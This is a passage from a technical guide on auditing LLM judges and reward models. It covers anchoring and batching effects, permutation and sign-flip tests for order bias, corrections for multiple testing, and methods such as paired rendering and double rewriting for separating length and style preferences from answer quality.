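Earlier ratings can also pull later ones towards them. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), eight models rated 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a prior score, drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4. This lowered the average rating for seven of the eight models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet's, which fell by 0.71 points. The ratings may have moved towards the invented score because it referred to the same text. Li and Ding's judges moved away from their earlier verdict,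 which was on a different item. In a follow-up on one model and task, a warning to disregard the information didn't reduce the effect, so a fresh call is a better safeguard than such a warning.

Other answers in the prompt can affect a judge's rating even if they carry no scores. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) showed six judges the same answer with and without other people's responses. The extra responses raised some judges' ratings and lowered others'.

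Scoring answers one at a time makes similar ones harder to tell apart. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that these scores tend to be high and closely clustered, with many ties. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 70B gave the preferred answer a strictly higher score in only 50.1% of pairs.

Batching can also make repeated ratings more useful. In *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking*, Korikov, Du and colleagues (2025) had three models rate how well passages answered a search query. When GPT-4o rated legal passages in separate calls, averaging 15 ratings per passage instead of using one raised its ranking score (NDCG@10, which rewards putting relevant passages near the top) from 44.9% to 46.8%. When it rated them in batches, the score rose from 43.8% to 51.3%. With 15 ratings per passage, the best method on all three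 datasets used shuffled batches. With 90 passages in a prompt, the models could barely distinguish relevant from irrelevant ones near the end, but they were far more consistent with batches of 30.

For simpler tasks, larger batches may be safe. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) had eight models classify tweets, and six stayed within two percentage points of their single-tweet accuracy with up to 100 tweets per prompt. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27 to 36 points in batches of 250 or more. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and in more than half of the configurations a larger batch was more accurate than one text per call. As with swaps, however, stable accuracy doesn't rule out an effect on individual verdicts.

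Batching saves less than it used to. Pipal and colleagues saved over 80% of token costs, mainly because the instructions appeared once instead of in every call. Model providers now discount a prompt's opening text when many calls share it, so the instructions have to come first to get the discount. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists prices for reused text between 2.5% and 10% of the normal input price, depending on the model, and OpenAI advertises discounts of up to 95%. Suppose the instructions take 2,000 tokens and each of 30 items takes 500. One batch uses 17,000 input tokens, and separate calls use 75,000. If reused instructions cost 10% of the normal price, the separate calls cost the same as 22,800 full-price tokens, ignoring any charge for storing the text. This is about a third more than the batch. Without the discount, they would cost more than four times as much as the batch.

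A judge that marks one answer on several criteria can also do so in one call or in separate calls, and the evidence on which is better is mixed. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found that putting all the criteria in one call reduced accuracy in seven of eight settings. The smaller of their two judges, Qwen2.5-3B, became more lenient, especially on criteria early and midway through the list. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), separate calls halved the halo effect, in which a general impression of an essay influences all its marks. However, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, compared 12 judges with human preferences in seven languages and found that separating the criteria made little difference on average. When the judges also had to explain their verdicts, separate calls reduced agreement with humans for every judge.

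*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a compromise between batches and isolated calls. The judge first scores a reference example from the same category as the request. The evaluator then includes that example and its score in a separate call for each of four candidate answers. The example may still influence the ratings, but it is the same for all four candidates. A shift that affects them equally can't change which one wins.

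## How do permutation tests work on judge data?

A judge that ignores order will still reverse some verdicts after a swap, because its output varies from call to call. A permutation test checks whether the data show a larger order effect than this variation would explain. The analyst calculates a statistic, such as the number of wins for the first slot, then recalculates it after rearranging the data in ways that would be equally likely if order had no effect. The p-value is the share of arrangements, including the original, whose statistic is at least as extreme as the original's.

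### Which rearrangements count

The analyst may rearrange the data only in ways that the null hypothesis and the actual randomisation allow. In Fisher's best-known example, a colleague said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. He prepared eight cups, four of each kind, and served them in random order. The two kinds can be arranged in 70 ways, so someone who can't taste the difference has a 1 in 70 chance of identifying every cup. Hemerik and Goeman (2019), in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea*, point out that this holds even if she favours certain sequences, because the randomness comes from Fisher's shuffling, not her guesses. In the same way, an auditor who chose the presentation orders at random can test a judge without knowing its tendencies.

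Rearranging anything that was not randomly assigned requires extra assumptions. Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, reanalyse a trial in which six hospital wards lost their weekend services one at a time, in random order. There are 720 possible orders, and comparing the observed difference in patients' length of stay with its value under each order gives a p-value of 0.083. Shuffling the patients' months of admission instead gives 0.0000 to four decimal places, but those months were not randomly assigned, and illnesses can be seasonal.

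### The sharp null

The null hypothesis for an order effect is that, for every item, the judge has the same probability of giving each content verdict in every order. Statisticians call this a sharp null because it covers each item, not just the average.

In Fisher's original version of the sharp null, each outcome is a fixed value that the treatment doesn't change. *A paradox from randomization-based causal inference* (2014) explains that this lets the analyst fill in every unobserved outcome. A judge that samples its output has no fixed verdict, but under the sharp null the recorded verdict was equally likely in any other order. The analyst can therefore keep the verdicts and redraw the orders.

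### One random order per item

Suppose a judge compares answers from systems X and Y once per question, in a random order. The test has four steps:

1. Record which answer won each comparison and which came first.
2. Count the wins for the first slot.
3. Keep the winners fixed, draw new orders by the method that produced the real ones, and count again.
4. Repeat this many times and compare the real count with the others.

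Suppose there are eight questions and the first slot wins all of them. If the auditor tossed a coin for each question, there were 256 equally likely sets of orders. Two of them give a result this extreme (eight wins for the first slot or none), so the two-sided p-value is 2/256, or 0.008. If the auditor instead put X first on exactly four questions, the same verdicts give a p-value of 2/70, or 0.029, because only 70 sets of orders were possible.

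With more questions, the analyst usually samples the rearrangements instead of listing them all. If *b* of *B* random rearrangements are at least as extreme as the real data, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+B}$$

Adding one to both the numerator and the denominator counts the real arrangement, so the p-value can't be zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) reports that many software packages omit these ones, which makes most published permutation p-values too small by about 1/*B*, where *B* is the number of random rearrangements.

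If each item is judged in only one order, this test can detect a general preference for one slot, but not order effects that favour different slots on different items and cancel out.

### Both orders with repeated calls

The auditor can look for order effects that vary between items by calling the judge five times on each item in each order, with the ten calls in random sequence. Under the sharp null hypothesis that order affects no verdict, the ten verdicts on an item are interchangeable. The auditor can therefore reassign the order labels at random within each item, choosing one of the 252 ways to assign five verdicts to the first order, and recalculate the statistic.

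Suppose the canal essay wins all five calls when it comes first and two of five when it comes second. Of the 252 ways to divide these seven wins and three losses between the two positions, 42 give a gap of at least three wins in either direction, so the p-value is 0.17. One item with ten calls is weak evidence, even with a gap of 60 percentage points. If two items show this gap in the same direction, the p-value for the summed gap is 2/144, or 0.014.

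The choice of statistic determines which effects the test can detect. Adding up the gaps with their signs is sensitive to a general preference for one slot, while adding up their squares also picks up effects that point in different directions. The statistic also has to change when the labels are shuffled. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models treat job applicants differently according to their names. It showed that one natural statistic, the gap between the highest and lowest score for the same profile, always gives a p-value of 1 because shuffling the names among the scores never changes which score is highest or lowest.

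At a temperature of zero, one call per order may be enough, but then there is nothing to test statistically. If the judge always returns the same verdict for the same prompt, there can be no reversals under the sharp null, so a single reversal disproves it. The 20 reversals in the earlier example of 100 pairs therefore disprove the sharp null for those pairs. A binomial test comparing the five reversals that favoured the first slot with the 15 that favoured the second gives a p-value of 0.041, but that concerns whether reversals would also lean towards the second slot on other pairs from the same source.

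This direct check assumes that the judge is deterministic. GPT-4.1 was not deterministic in Yorke's reruns, so an auditor should first run some prompts more than once. If the verdicts vary, the auditor needs to call the judge repeatedly in both orders and use the test above.

### Comparing two systems by flipping signs

Evaluators more often want to know whether system X is better than system Y. For each question, the analyst subtracts Y's share of wins from X's and averages the result over both orders, so that a constant position bias can't favour either system. If the systems are equally good, a difference of +0.6 is as likely as one of −0.6. The analyst therefore flips the signs of the differences in every possible combination and adds up the differences each time.

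In this invented example, the judge made five calls in each order on five unrelated questions.

| Question | X wins | Y wins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | +1.0 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | +0.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | +0.6 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | +0.4 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | −0.2 |

The differences add up to 2.6. Five signs have 32 combinations, and the totals furthest from zero are:

| Signs, questions 1 to 5 | Total |
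|---|---|
| + + + + + | 3.0 |
| + + + + − (the real data) | 2.6 |
| + + + − + | 2.2 |
| − − − + − | −2.2 |
| − − − − + | −2.6 |
| − − − − − | −3.0 |

Four of the 32 combinations give a total at least as far from zero as 2.6, so the p-value is 0.125. Even if X had won on all five questions, the p-value would have been 2/32, or 0.0625. With five independent units, a two-sided test can never reach the usual 5% level, however many calls the judge makes on each unit. The smallest possible p-value is 0.031 with six units and 0.002 with ten.

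Questions with a difference of zero don't affect the p-value, because flipping the sign of zero changes nothing. With one call per order, this includes every question on which the two verdicts disagree. If the verdicts disagree on four of ten questions, the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.002 to 0.031.

Nobody assigned the names X and Y at random, so this test relies on an assumption rather than a physical shuffle. Zhang and Zhao would call it a quasi-randomisation test. Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024), in *Randomization Inference*, state the assumption as symmetry around zero. It holds if the two systems draw their answers to each question from the same distribution, but it can fail if they are equal only on average, as when X is slightly better on most questions and much worse on a few. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that such tests are often still approximately valid in large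 samples.

### A randomised Latin square

Suppose the same four systems answer four questions, and the judge picks the best answer to each question in a single call. The auditor takes a Williams square, randomly numbers the systems, and randomly assigns each question one row. To test whether the judge prefers the first slot, the auditor keeps the winners fixed, repeats both random steps, and counts how many winners land in the first slot.

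In a Latin square with four systems and four questions, each system stands first exactly once. If each system wins one question and all four winners stood first, the one-sided p-value is 1/24, or 0.042. Shuffling each question's answers separately would give 1/256, or 0.004. That is about ten times too small, because once three winners are in the first slot, the fourth has to be there too and adds no evidence. With several squares, the analyst redraws each one separately.

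Comparing the real data with only a few hand-picked rearrangements can produce p-values that are too small. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (Ramdas, Barber and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with four random numbers and three arrangements, including the original. The p-value is 1/3 half the time, whereas a valid test would give a value that low at most a third of the time. The paper describes a correction, but an auditor who randomised the orders can avoid the problem by redrawing the whole design from scratch.

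Usami and colleagues applied this kind of test to AI judges in the 102-item study. Each question had four calls with differing answers, one for each combination of instruction and answer order, and the researchers randomised their sequence. They then kept each call's result at its original point in time and reassigned the sequences within the original groups of questions 99,999 times. The test for a general order effect gave a corrected p-value of 0.192 for both judges. The drop in accuracy under the strict instruction was significant for both (p = 0.00002 and p = 0.0003). These tests can reject only the hypothesis that nothing in the schedule mattered. Attributing the drop to the instruction also requires assuming that the service was stable and that earlier calls didn't affect later ones.

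### Choosing the unit

The most damaging mistake is to treat calls as independent. In the example with five questions, X won 38 of 50 calls. A binomial test on the calls gives a p-value of 0.0003, while flipping one sign per question gives 0.125. The ten calls on each question compare the same two answers, so they mostly repeat the same evidence. The mistake can mislead even with only two calls per question, one in each order. If X wins all ten of those calls, treating them as independent gives a p-value of 0.002 instead of 0.0625.

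*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* reports a check that never wrongly switched on a bias correction in 6,000 decisions. If the decisions were independent, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 0.05%. The paper's bound is 6%, which corresponds to about 50 independent units.

A dataset may also have few independent questions. *FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compares models on 136 software-deployment tasks that come in 14 families of related scenarios. Its permutation test flips signs by family, which gives 16,384 combinations. Gemini 3.6 Flash solved 75.0% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 72.8%, and the test found no clear difference (p = 0.59). Gemini 3.6 Flash's lead over a smaller Gemini model was clear (p = 0.0015). Programs scored these tasks, not an AI judge, but judge data with several versions of the same question also need the signs for those versions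 flipped together.

When several judges score the same questions, the analyst should average their scores within each question before flipping signs, because the judges may all be responding to the same lucky answers. If three judges all prefer X on the same five questions, flipping 15 signs separately gives a p-value of 0.00006, as if the 15 judgments were independent. The analyst should flip five signs instead. When testing for order effects, the analyst can pool judges if each had its own random orders. Li and Ding's three judges saw the same 200 orders, so a test on their combined data would have to redraw one set of orders for all three.

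Rearrangements should also stay within blocks, which are groups of results that share a question, profile or source. Morla and colleagues prove that their test is exact if the analyst shuffles names within each applicant profile. Shuffling across profiles would mix strong applicants with weak ones and break the matching.

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI graders favoured solutions by OpenAI's models. Eleven models each attempted six olympiad problems four times, and the researchers shuffled the labels "OpenAI" and "non-OpenAI" over all the solutions. This split up each model's 24 solutions, which share a label and a style. If each model's solutions are kept together, there are only 330 ways to choose which four of the 11 models count as OpenAI's. Using the published total scores, three of the 330 give a gap between o4-mini's grades and the human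 grades at least as large as the real one, for a p-value of 0.009. The finding that o4-mini favoured OpenAI's solutions therefore still holds, but with far less evidence than if all 264 solutions were independent. The labels also weren't randomly assigned, so the cause could be a clearer writing style.

### Correcting for many tests

An auditor who tests 20 unbiased judges at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent. Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, even if they aren't. The auditor sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/*m*, the second with 0.05/(*m* − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Only the p-values before that one count as significant.

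| p-value | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | Significant |
| 0.015 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | Significant |
| 0.030 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | Not significant, stop |
| 0.040 | 0.05 | Not tested |

The third and fourth p-values would have passed on their own. The correction also raises the number of units an audit needs. With ten tests, the smallest p-value has to be at most 0.005, which takes at least nine units in a sign-flip test.

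The analyst should decide in advance which tests to group together when correcting for multiple comparisons. When a judge produced too many invalid outputs to evaluate, Usami and colleagues kept the test in its group and gave it a p-value of 1. Morla and colleagues changed their group after noticing that some results appeared twice, once for 12 profiles and once for a larger set containing the same 12. Their correction limits the share of false positives among the significant results and is more lenient than Holm's. They reported that four results remained significant with the revised group, compared with six under the original plan.

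### Binomial and bootstrap tests in the "Coin Flip Judge" study

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (June 2026) tested two judges on 29 questions. Each judge compared a pair of answers to each question, with 50 calls per question and the order chosen at random for each call. GPT-4o-mini mostly chose "A" on 21 of the 29 questions. A binomial test against an even split gives p = 0.024, and the paper concludes that the judge favours the first slot. GPT-4.1-mini mostly chose "A" on 17, which is not significant (p = 0.458).

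The arithmetic is correct, but the paper uses "A" both for the answer shown first and for the answer written by GPT-4o-mini. It also acknowledges that GPT-4o-mini may have favoured answers from its own model family, which could explain the result only if "A" means GPT-4o-mini's answer. The results on individual questions suggest the same reading. On several questions, GPT-4o-mini chose "A" in all 50 calls, which would mean it ignored the content completely if "A" were the first slot, but only that it had a steady preference if "A" were its own answer. The 21 questions are therefore weak evidence of position bias.

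The paper also tests each question separately and finds "significant position bias" on 24 of 29, meaning that one label won at least 33 of the 50 calls. The null hypothesis is an even split, which any judge with a clear preference between two answers will violate. Holm's correction wouldn't fix this, because all 24 results for GPT-4o-mini would stay significant, judging by the published table and assuming there were few ties. A permutation test would instead compare an answer's win rate when it came first with its win rate when it came second, so it wouldn't matter whether those rates were near 50% or 95%. This requires a record of the order used in every call.

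A binomial test gives exactly the same answer as the permutation test when a coin toss decided the order within each item and the statistic is the number of first-slot wins, so it is fine to use in that case. For paired pass-or-fail outcomes, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends McNemar's test, which is a binomial test on the items where the two results differ. For scores that can't be written as an average over items, it recommends a paired bootstrap or permutation test.

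The bootstrap is better suited to measuring an effect than to testing for one. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports that GPT-4o-mini's average share of minority votes was 13.3%, with a bootstrap 95% interval of 7.7% to 19.4%. With few units the interval can be too narrow, as in Li and Ding's simulation with 30 batches, while a permutation test remains exact if its assumptions hold. A bootstrap interval also can't separate causes that are mixed in the data. The order varied between calls, so the 13.3% may include order effects as well as random variation. Order effects may also contribute to the minority votes that remained at a temperature of zero (2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini), which the paper attributes to technical variation in the service.

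### What to fix before the first call

A permutation test protects against false positives only if the auditor chooses the statistic, the unit and the group of tests before seeing the results. The judge must also stay the same. Usami and colleagues define a judge as the combination of model version, chat template, instructions, decoding settings, parser and serving software, and treat a change to any of these as a new judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, even rewording the instructions without changing their meaning altered the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

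The parser, which extracts the verdict from the judge's output, needs a fixed rule for invalid outputs. Usami and colleagues accepted only a single JSON object and set aside any judge with more than 1% invalid outputs. Devstral Small 2 wrapped 211 of its 612 responses in formatting marks, which made them invalid. It did so in 188 of 306 calls with the neutral instruction but only 23 of 306 with the strict one. Dropping the invalid responses would have meant comparing the two instructions on different sets of questions. Repairing them would have meant choosing a new rule after seeing the results. An auditor can avoid both problems by deciding in advance to count invalid outputs as failures or as a separate verdict.

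The schedule matters because a provider can change a model or its servers without notice. If all the calls in one order run on Monday and those in the other order on Tuesday, a change overnight will look like an order effect. Usami and colleagues spread their calls over 12 blocks of time and balanced the orders and instructions within the design. If the analyst randomises the sequence, then keeps each verdict at its original time and redraws only the order labels, the test remains valid under the sharp null even if the judge becomes stricter halfway through. Randomisation doesn't protect the test against one call influencing another, for example through a cache that returns an earlier response.

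### From these items to others

A test that redraws the orders applies only to the items and the judge in the experiment. It can show that order affected verdicts on these 100 pairs, but not that it would affect verdicts on next month's pairs. To generalize to new pairs, the auditor has to sample items from the population of interest and treat each item as one unit, as in the sign-flip test. Public benchmarks are rarely random samples of the items a judge will evaluate in use.

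The p-value also doesn't measure the size of an effect. With enough calls, a shift of half a percentage point becomes significant, while with only five questions, even an effect in the same direction on every question doesn't. An audit should therefore report the effect size and its uncertainty beside the p-value.

A difference between two systems that is significant under one judge may not be significant under another. *Autorubric* (2026) compares two research assistants, Gemini DeepResearch and OpenAI DeepResearch, on 65 questions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Gemini led by 0.073 (p = 0.003). With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, it led by 0.039 (p = 0.219). Both judges favoured the same system and their 95% intervals overlap widely, so the results don't contradict each other, but someone who used only the second judge would have reported no clear difference. *Swapping the Judge Changes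 the Ranking* (2026) addresses this directly by taking the pairs of systems for which a judge finds a significant difference and counting how often human votes favour the same system.

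## Can length and style bias be separated from quality?

Reordering answers can't remove a preference for length, because a long answer is still long in every position. Comparisons alone can't show how much of an answer's lead comes from its style. The evaluator needs other information, such as a few trusted labels or versions of the same answer in different styles.

### Why comparisons can't identify a style preference

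*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* adds a style term to the Bradley-Terry model. When answer *i* comes first, the log-odds that it beats *j* are

$$\theta_i - \theta_j + c\,(x_i - x_j) + b$$

Here θ is an answer's quality, *x* is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, *c* is the bonus the judge gives for length, and *b* is the position bias. Now add any amount δ to the quality of every long answer and subtract δ from the bonus:

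$$(\theta_i + \delta x_i) - (\theta_j + \delta x_j) + (c-\delta)(x_i - x_j) + b$$
$$= \theta_i - \theta_j + \delta(x_i - x_j) + (c-\delta)(x_i - x_j) + b$$
$$= \theta_i - \theta_j + c\,(x_i - x_j) + b$$

The new values give every comparison the same probability as the old ones, so no number of comparisons can choose between them.

Suppose the canal essay is long, the railway essay is short, and the canal essay leads by 1.0 after a swap has removed the position bias. The canal essay could be better by 1.0, and the judge could have no length bias. The two essays could be equally good, and the judge could add 1.0 for length. Or the railway essay could be better by 0.5, and the judge could add 1.5 for length. Adding a long essay on steam doesn't help, because raising the quality of both long essays and lowering the length bonus by the same amount would leave every comparison unchanged.

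Position bias can be separated from quality because its term changes sign when the canal essay moves to the second slot, while the essay's quality stays the same. The length term has the same sign in both orders, so swapping the order doesn't separate length bias from quality.

The researchers checked the proof on verdicts from four open-weight judges. They fixed the bonus at a series of values and, for each one, fitted the qualities and the position bias to the verdicts. If the data contained any information about the bonus, some values would fit better than others. In all 48 sets of answers, every value fitted equally well to four decimal places.

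### What a correction assumes

An analyst can still get an estimate of the bonus by adding a prior, which pulls the qualities and the bonus towards zero. The prior then picks one of the equally good explanations. Let φ be an answer's apparent quality, θ + *cx*, which comparisons can measure. With a weak prior on the bonus and plenty of data, the formula in the paper reduces to approximately

$$\hat{c} \approx \bar{\varphi}_{\text{long}} - \bar{\varphi}_{\text{short}}$$

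The correction treats the long answers' entire average lead as bias, which is right only if long and short answers are equally good on average.

The researchers first tested the correction on data they had designed to satisfy this assumption. They built sets of 30 answers about the Moon, with six true or false statements in each answer. In about half the answers, they added an authoritative-sounding but empty clause after each statement. The task was to find the five answers in each set that contained only true statements.

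| Judge | Top answers found, uncorrected | Top answers found, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 82% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 64% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 87% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 80% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% |

The gains were individually significant only for Llama and Qwen, which judged ten sets each, while Opus judged only one. Across the five judges with large gains, taking a majority vote over both orders left the average unchanged at 61%. Removing the average effect of length from the finished scores raised it to 85%, the same as the full model, so the choice of statistical method matters less than the assumption behind it.

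Extra length sometimes improves an answer. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini always chose the elaborated version of two answers with the same content, but judges penalised obvious filler. On existing datasets, the effect of the correction depended on whether the reference verdicts also favoured longer answers.

| Dataset | Measure | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, Neighbor subset | Agreement with human labels | 58% | 86% |
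| LLMBar, Manual subset | Agreement with human labels | 63% | 80% |
| LLMBar, Natural subset | Agreement with human labels | 94% | 93% |
| SummEval | Top summaries found | 52% | 43% |
| Nectar | Top two answers found | 58% | 52% |

LLMBar tests whether judges can recognise which answer follows the instructions. In its Neighbor and Manual subsets, the worse answer is designed to look attractive. GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer in 40% of the Neighbor pairs, although the longer answer was better in only 13%. In SummEval, human readers gave longer summaries higher scores, so correcting for length removed real differences in quality.

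The LLMBar correction was learned from the human labels, so it doesn't show that an analyst could have found the correction from the judge's verdicts alone. Nectar's reference ranking came from GPT-4, which itself rewards detail, so the correction may have reduced agreement with another biased judge.

In simulations, the correction helped less as the correlation between length and quality grew, and eventually did harm. The correlation at which it became harmful ranged from 0.22 to 0.60, depending mainly on the strength of the judge's bias and the number of answers, so evaluators have no general threshold to apply to a new task.

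### A check against trusted labels

The same paper proposes a check that doesn't require knowing the correlation. The evaluator gets verdicts on a few pairs from people or a stronger judge they trust, and uses the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with those verdicts at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does.

The researchers tested this on 60 sets of answers from five judges, drawing the trusted pairs 100 times for each set. With five trusted pairs, the check wrongly switched on the correction in 2 of 6,000 decisions. With ten or more, it made no such errors, although the upper bound on the error rate is still 6%.

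The check also often failed to approve useful corrections, switching them on only 22% of the time with five trusted pairs and 59% with 40. With 40 pairs, 76% of top answers were found, compared with 61% without correction and 85% with the correction always on. Those 40 labels cost about 14 cents from a strong judge, ten times as much as the cheap judge's own comparisons. An evaluator can reuse the decision on similar material, but has to repeat the check on material where length might relate to quality differently.

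### Writing the same content in two styles

Paired rendering supplies the missing information through the experimental design. The evaluator writes a short and a long version of each answer, and the analysis treats both as equal in quality. The analysis therefore cannot raise the quality of the long version alone, as the proof required for δ.

Comparing the long and short versions of the same essay measures the length bonus directly. The log-odds that the long version wins are *c* + *b* when it comes first and *c* − *b* when it comes second. If the long canal essay beats the short one 82% of the time when it comes first and 62% when it comes second, the log-odds are 1.5 and 0.5, so the length bonus *c* is 1.0 and the position bias *b* is 0.5. The long canal essay led the short railway essay by 1.0 in the earlier example, so length explains the whole lead.

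The unpaired analysis gave each version of an answer its own quality, while the paired analysis of the same verdicts gave both versions one shared quality. The table shows how much the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, changed as the bonus varied within one unit of its estimate.

| Different contents | Answers | Comparisons | Unpaired | Paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 240 | 0.0 | 10.8 |
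| 15 | 30 | 870 | 0.0 | 30.8 |
| 25 | 50 | 2,450 | 0.0 | 75.3 |
| 40 | 80 | 6,320 | 0.0 | 172.7 |

A difference of 10.8 means that the verdicts are about 49,000 times as probable under the best value of the bonus as under the worst value in the range. The calculation treats comparisons as independent, although many of them reuse the same answers, so it probably overstates the certainty. The contrast with the unpaired column, where multiplying the comparisons by 26 added nothing, doesn't depend on the independence assumption.

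Paired rendering replaces one assumption with a narrower one, that the two versions are equally good. This was reasonable for the Moon answers because the extra clauses added no content. If the longer version of an essay is clearer, the estimated bonus will include that real improvement. Human readers can check a sample of the pairs for such differences. The model also assumes that the judge gives the same bonus whatever the content, but the bonus may differ between a short factual answer and a long argument.

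### Style and quality in reward-model benchmarks

A reward model's scores mix style and quality, and benchmarks can hide this. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solution always gives its result in a LaTeX box, and the wrong one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. A model could get a perfect score by recognising the box. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, and accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%.

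Swapping one format for another is easy, but changing length, tone or vagueness requires rewriting the text, which evaluators usually leave to a language model. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show in *RATE* how a single rewrite can mislead. They added typing errors to film reviews that started with a vowel, then tested whether starting with a vowel affected a reward model's score, which it shouldn't. GPT-4o was told to change only the first word, but it also corrected the errors, so a change in score could have come from the corrections.

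| Version of one review | Starts with a vowel | Typing errors | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewritten | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewritten back | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel costs 2.0 points. The remedy is to rewrite the review a second time, restoring the vowel, and to compare the two rewrites. Both have had their spelling corrected, and the difference is zero. For an answer *y* that has the feature, the estimated effect is

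$$r\big(\text{restore}(\text{remove}(y))\big) - r\big(\text{remove}(y)\big)$$

The average of these differences is unbiased if rewriting has the same side effects whether it adds or removes the feature, and if those side effects add the same amount to the reward with or without the feature. Length is a difficult case because a model may add facts when asked to lengthen an answer and cut them when asked to shorten it.

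Reber and colleagues estimated much smaller length effects in leading reward models when they used double rewriting than when they compared the average scores of long and short answers. They suggest that reported length bias may be mostly an artefact of the simpler comparison. But in *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) still found length bias in five strong reward models, along with a preference for the styles of particular language models.

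### Five features and a human reference

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting to test five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers produced a pair of answers to each of 100 questions, with the two answers differing mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers tested four reward models trained on the same preference data, as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges.

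Skew is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share in which the model disagrees with the human majority, and it averaged 39.4% for the reward models.

Comparing the models with people changes the interpretation considerably. Models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, the most extreme preference reported, but the reward models' miscalibration was lowest for lists, at about 15%, because people liked them too. It was above 50% for jargon and vagueness. The reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did but disagreed with the human majority on roughly 40% of pairs, so they often chose flattery on different pairs. Two groups of people would also disagree on some pairs. The general-purpose judges chose the flattering answer 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

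The training data partly explains these biases. When only one of two answers had list formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. A reward model could learn these features as shortcuts. Across the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

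Bharadwaj and colleagues then fine-tuned the reward models on pairs in which they had added a feature to the rejected answer. Average miscalibration fell to 32.5%, dropping 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Before this training, the reward models chose lists as often as people did and flattery less often, so the training overcorrected. Removing a preference that people share also made the scores worse on SummEval.

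### Searching for unknown preferences

A fixed list of features can miss preferences that nobody thought to test. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose specific reasons why a reward model scored one answer above another. They tested each reason in both directions. If a reason is correct, adding the feature it names to the lower-scoring answer should raise that answer's score, and removing the feature from the higher-scoring answer should lower its score.

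In the best configuration, the proposed reasons passed the first test 65% of the time, the second 59%, and both 48%. GPT-4o's explanations for the same reward model passed both tests 36% of the time. Irrelevant edits that moved each score up or down at random would pass both about a quarter of the time, so even the 48% includes some passes due to chance.

For one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, the search found six suspicious preferences:

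- padding
- polished language
- repeating the user's own context
- adding neighbouring topics
- assertive wording
- precise-looking statements of uncertainty

Fine-tuning on pairs with these features added to the rejected answer raised the model's score on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such tricks, from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so the targeted examples account for less than a third of the gain. On JudgeBench, a test of general ability, the score fell from 63.5% to 62.2%.

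One of the published examples shows why such edits are hard to interpret. The question was why cattle can fly, and the lower-scoring answer contradicted itself about whether they can. To test a preference for direct answers, the rewriting model added an opening sentence saying that cattle cannot fly, and the reward rose from 0.3 to 3.0. The new answer was both more direct and more clearly correct, so it is unclear which change raised the reward.

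### Comparing with harmless edits

The main objection to counterfactual rewriting is that every edit changes more than the intended feature. Yang, Levy and colleagues argue in *Compared to What?* (2026) that researchers should compare each targeted edit with one that keeps the meaning. In 919 medical questions, changing the patient's gender altered the model's answer 14.9% of the time, but paraphrasing a single sentence altered it 14.1% of the time, so the first figure alone is weak evidence of gender bias.

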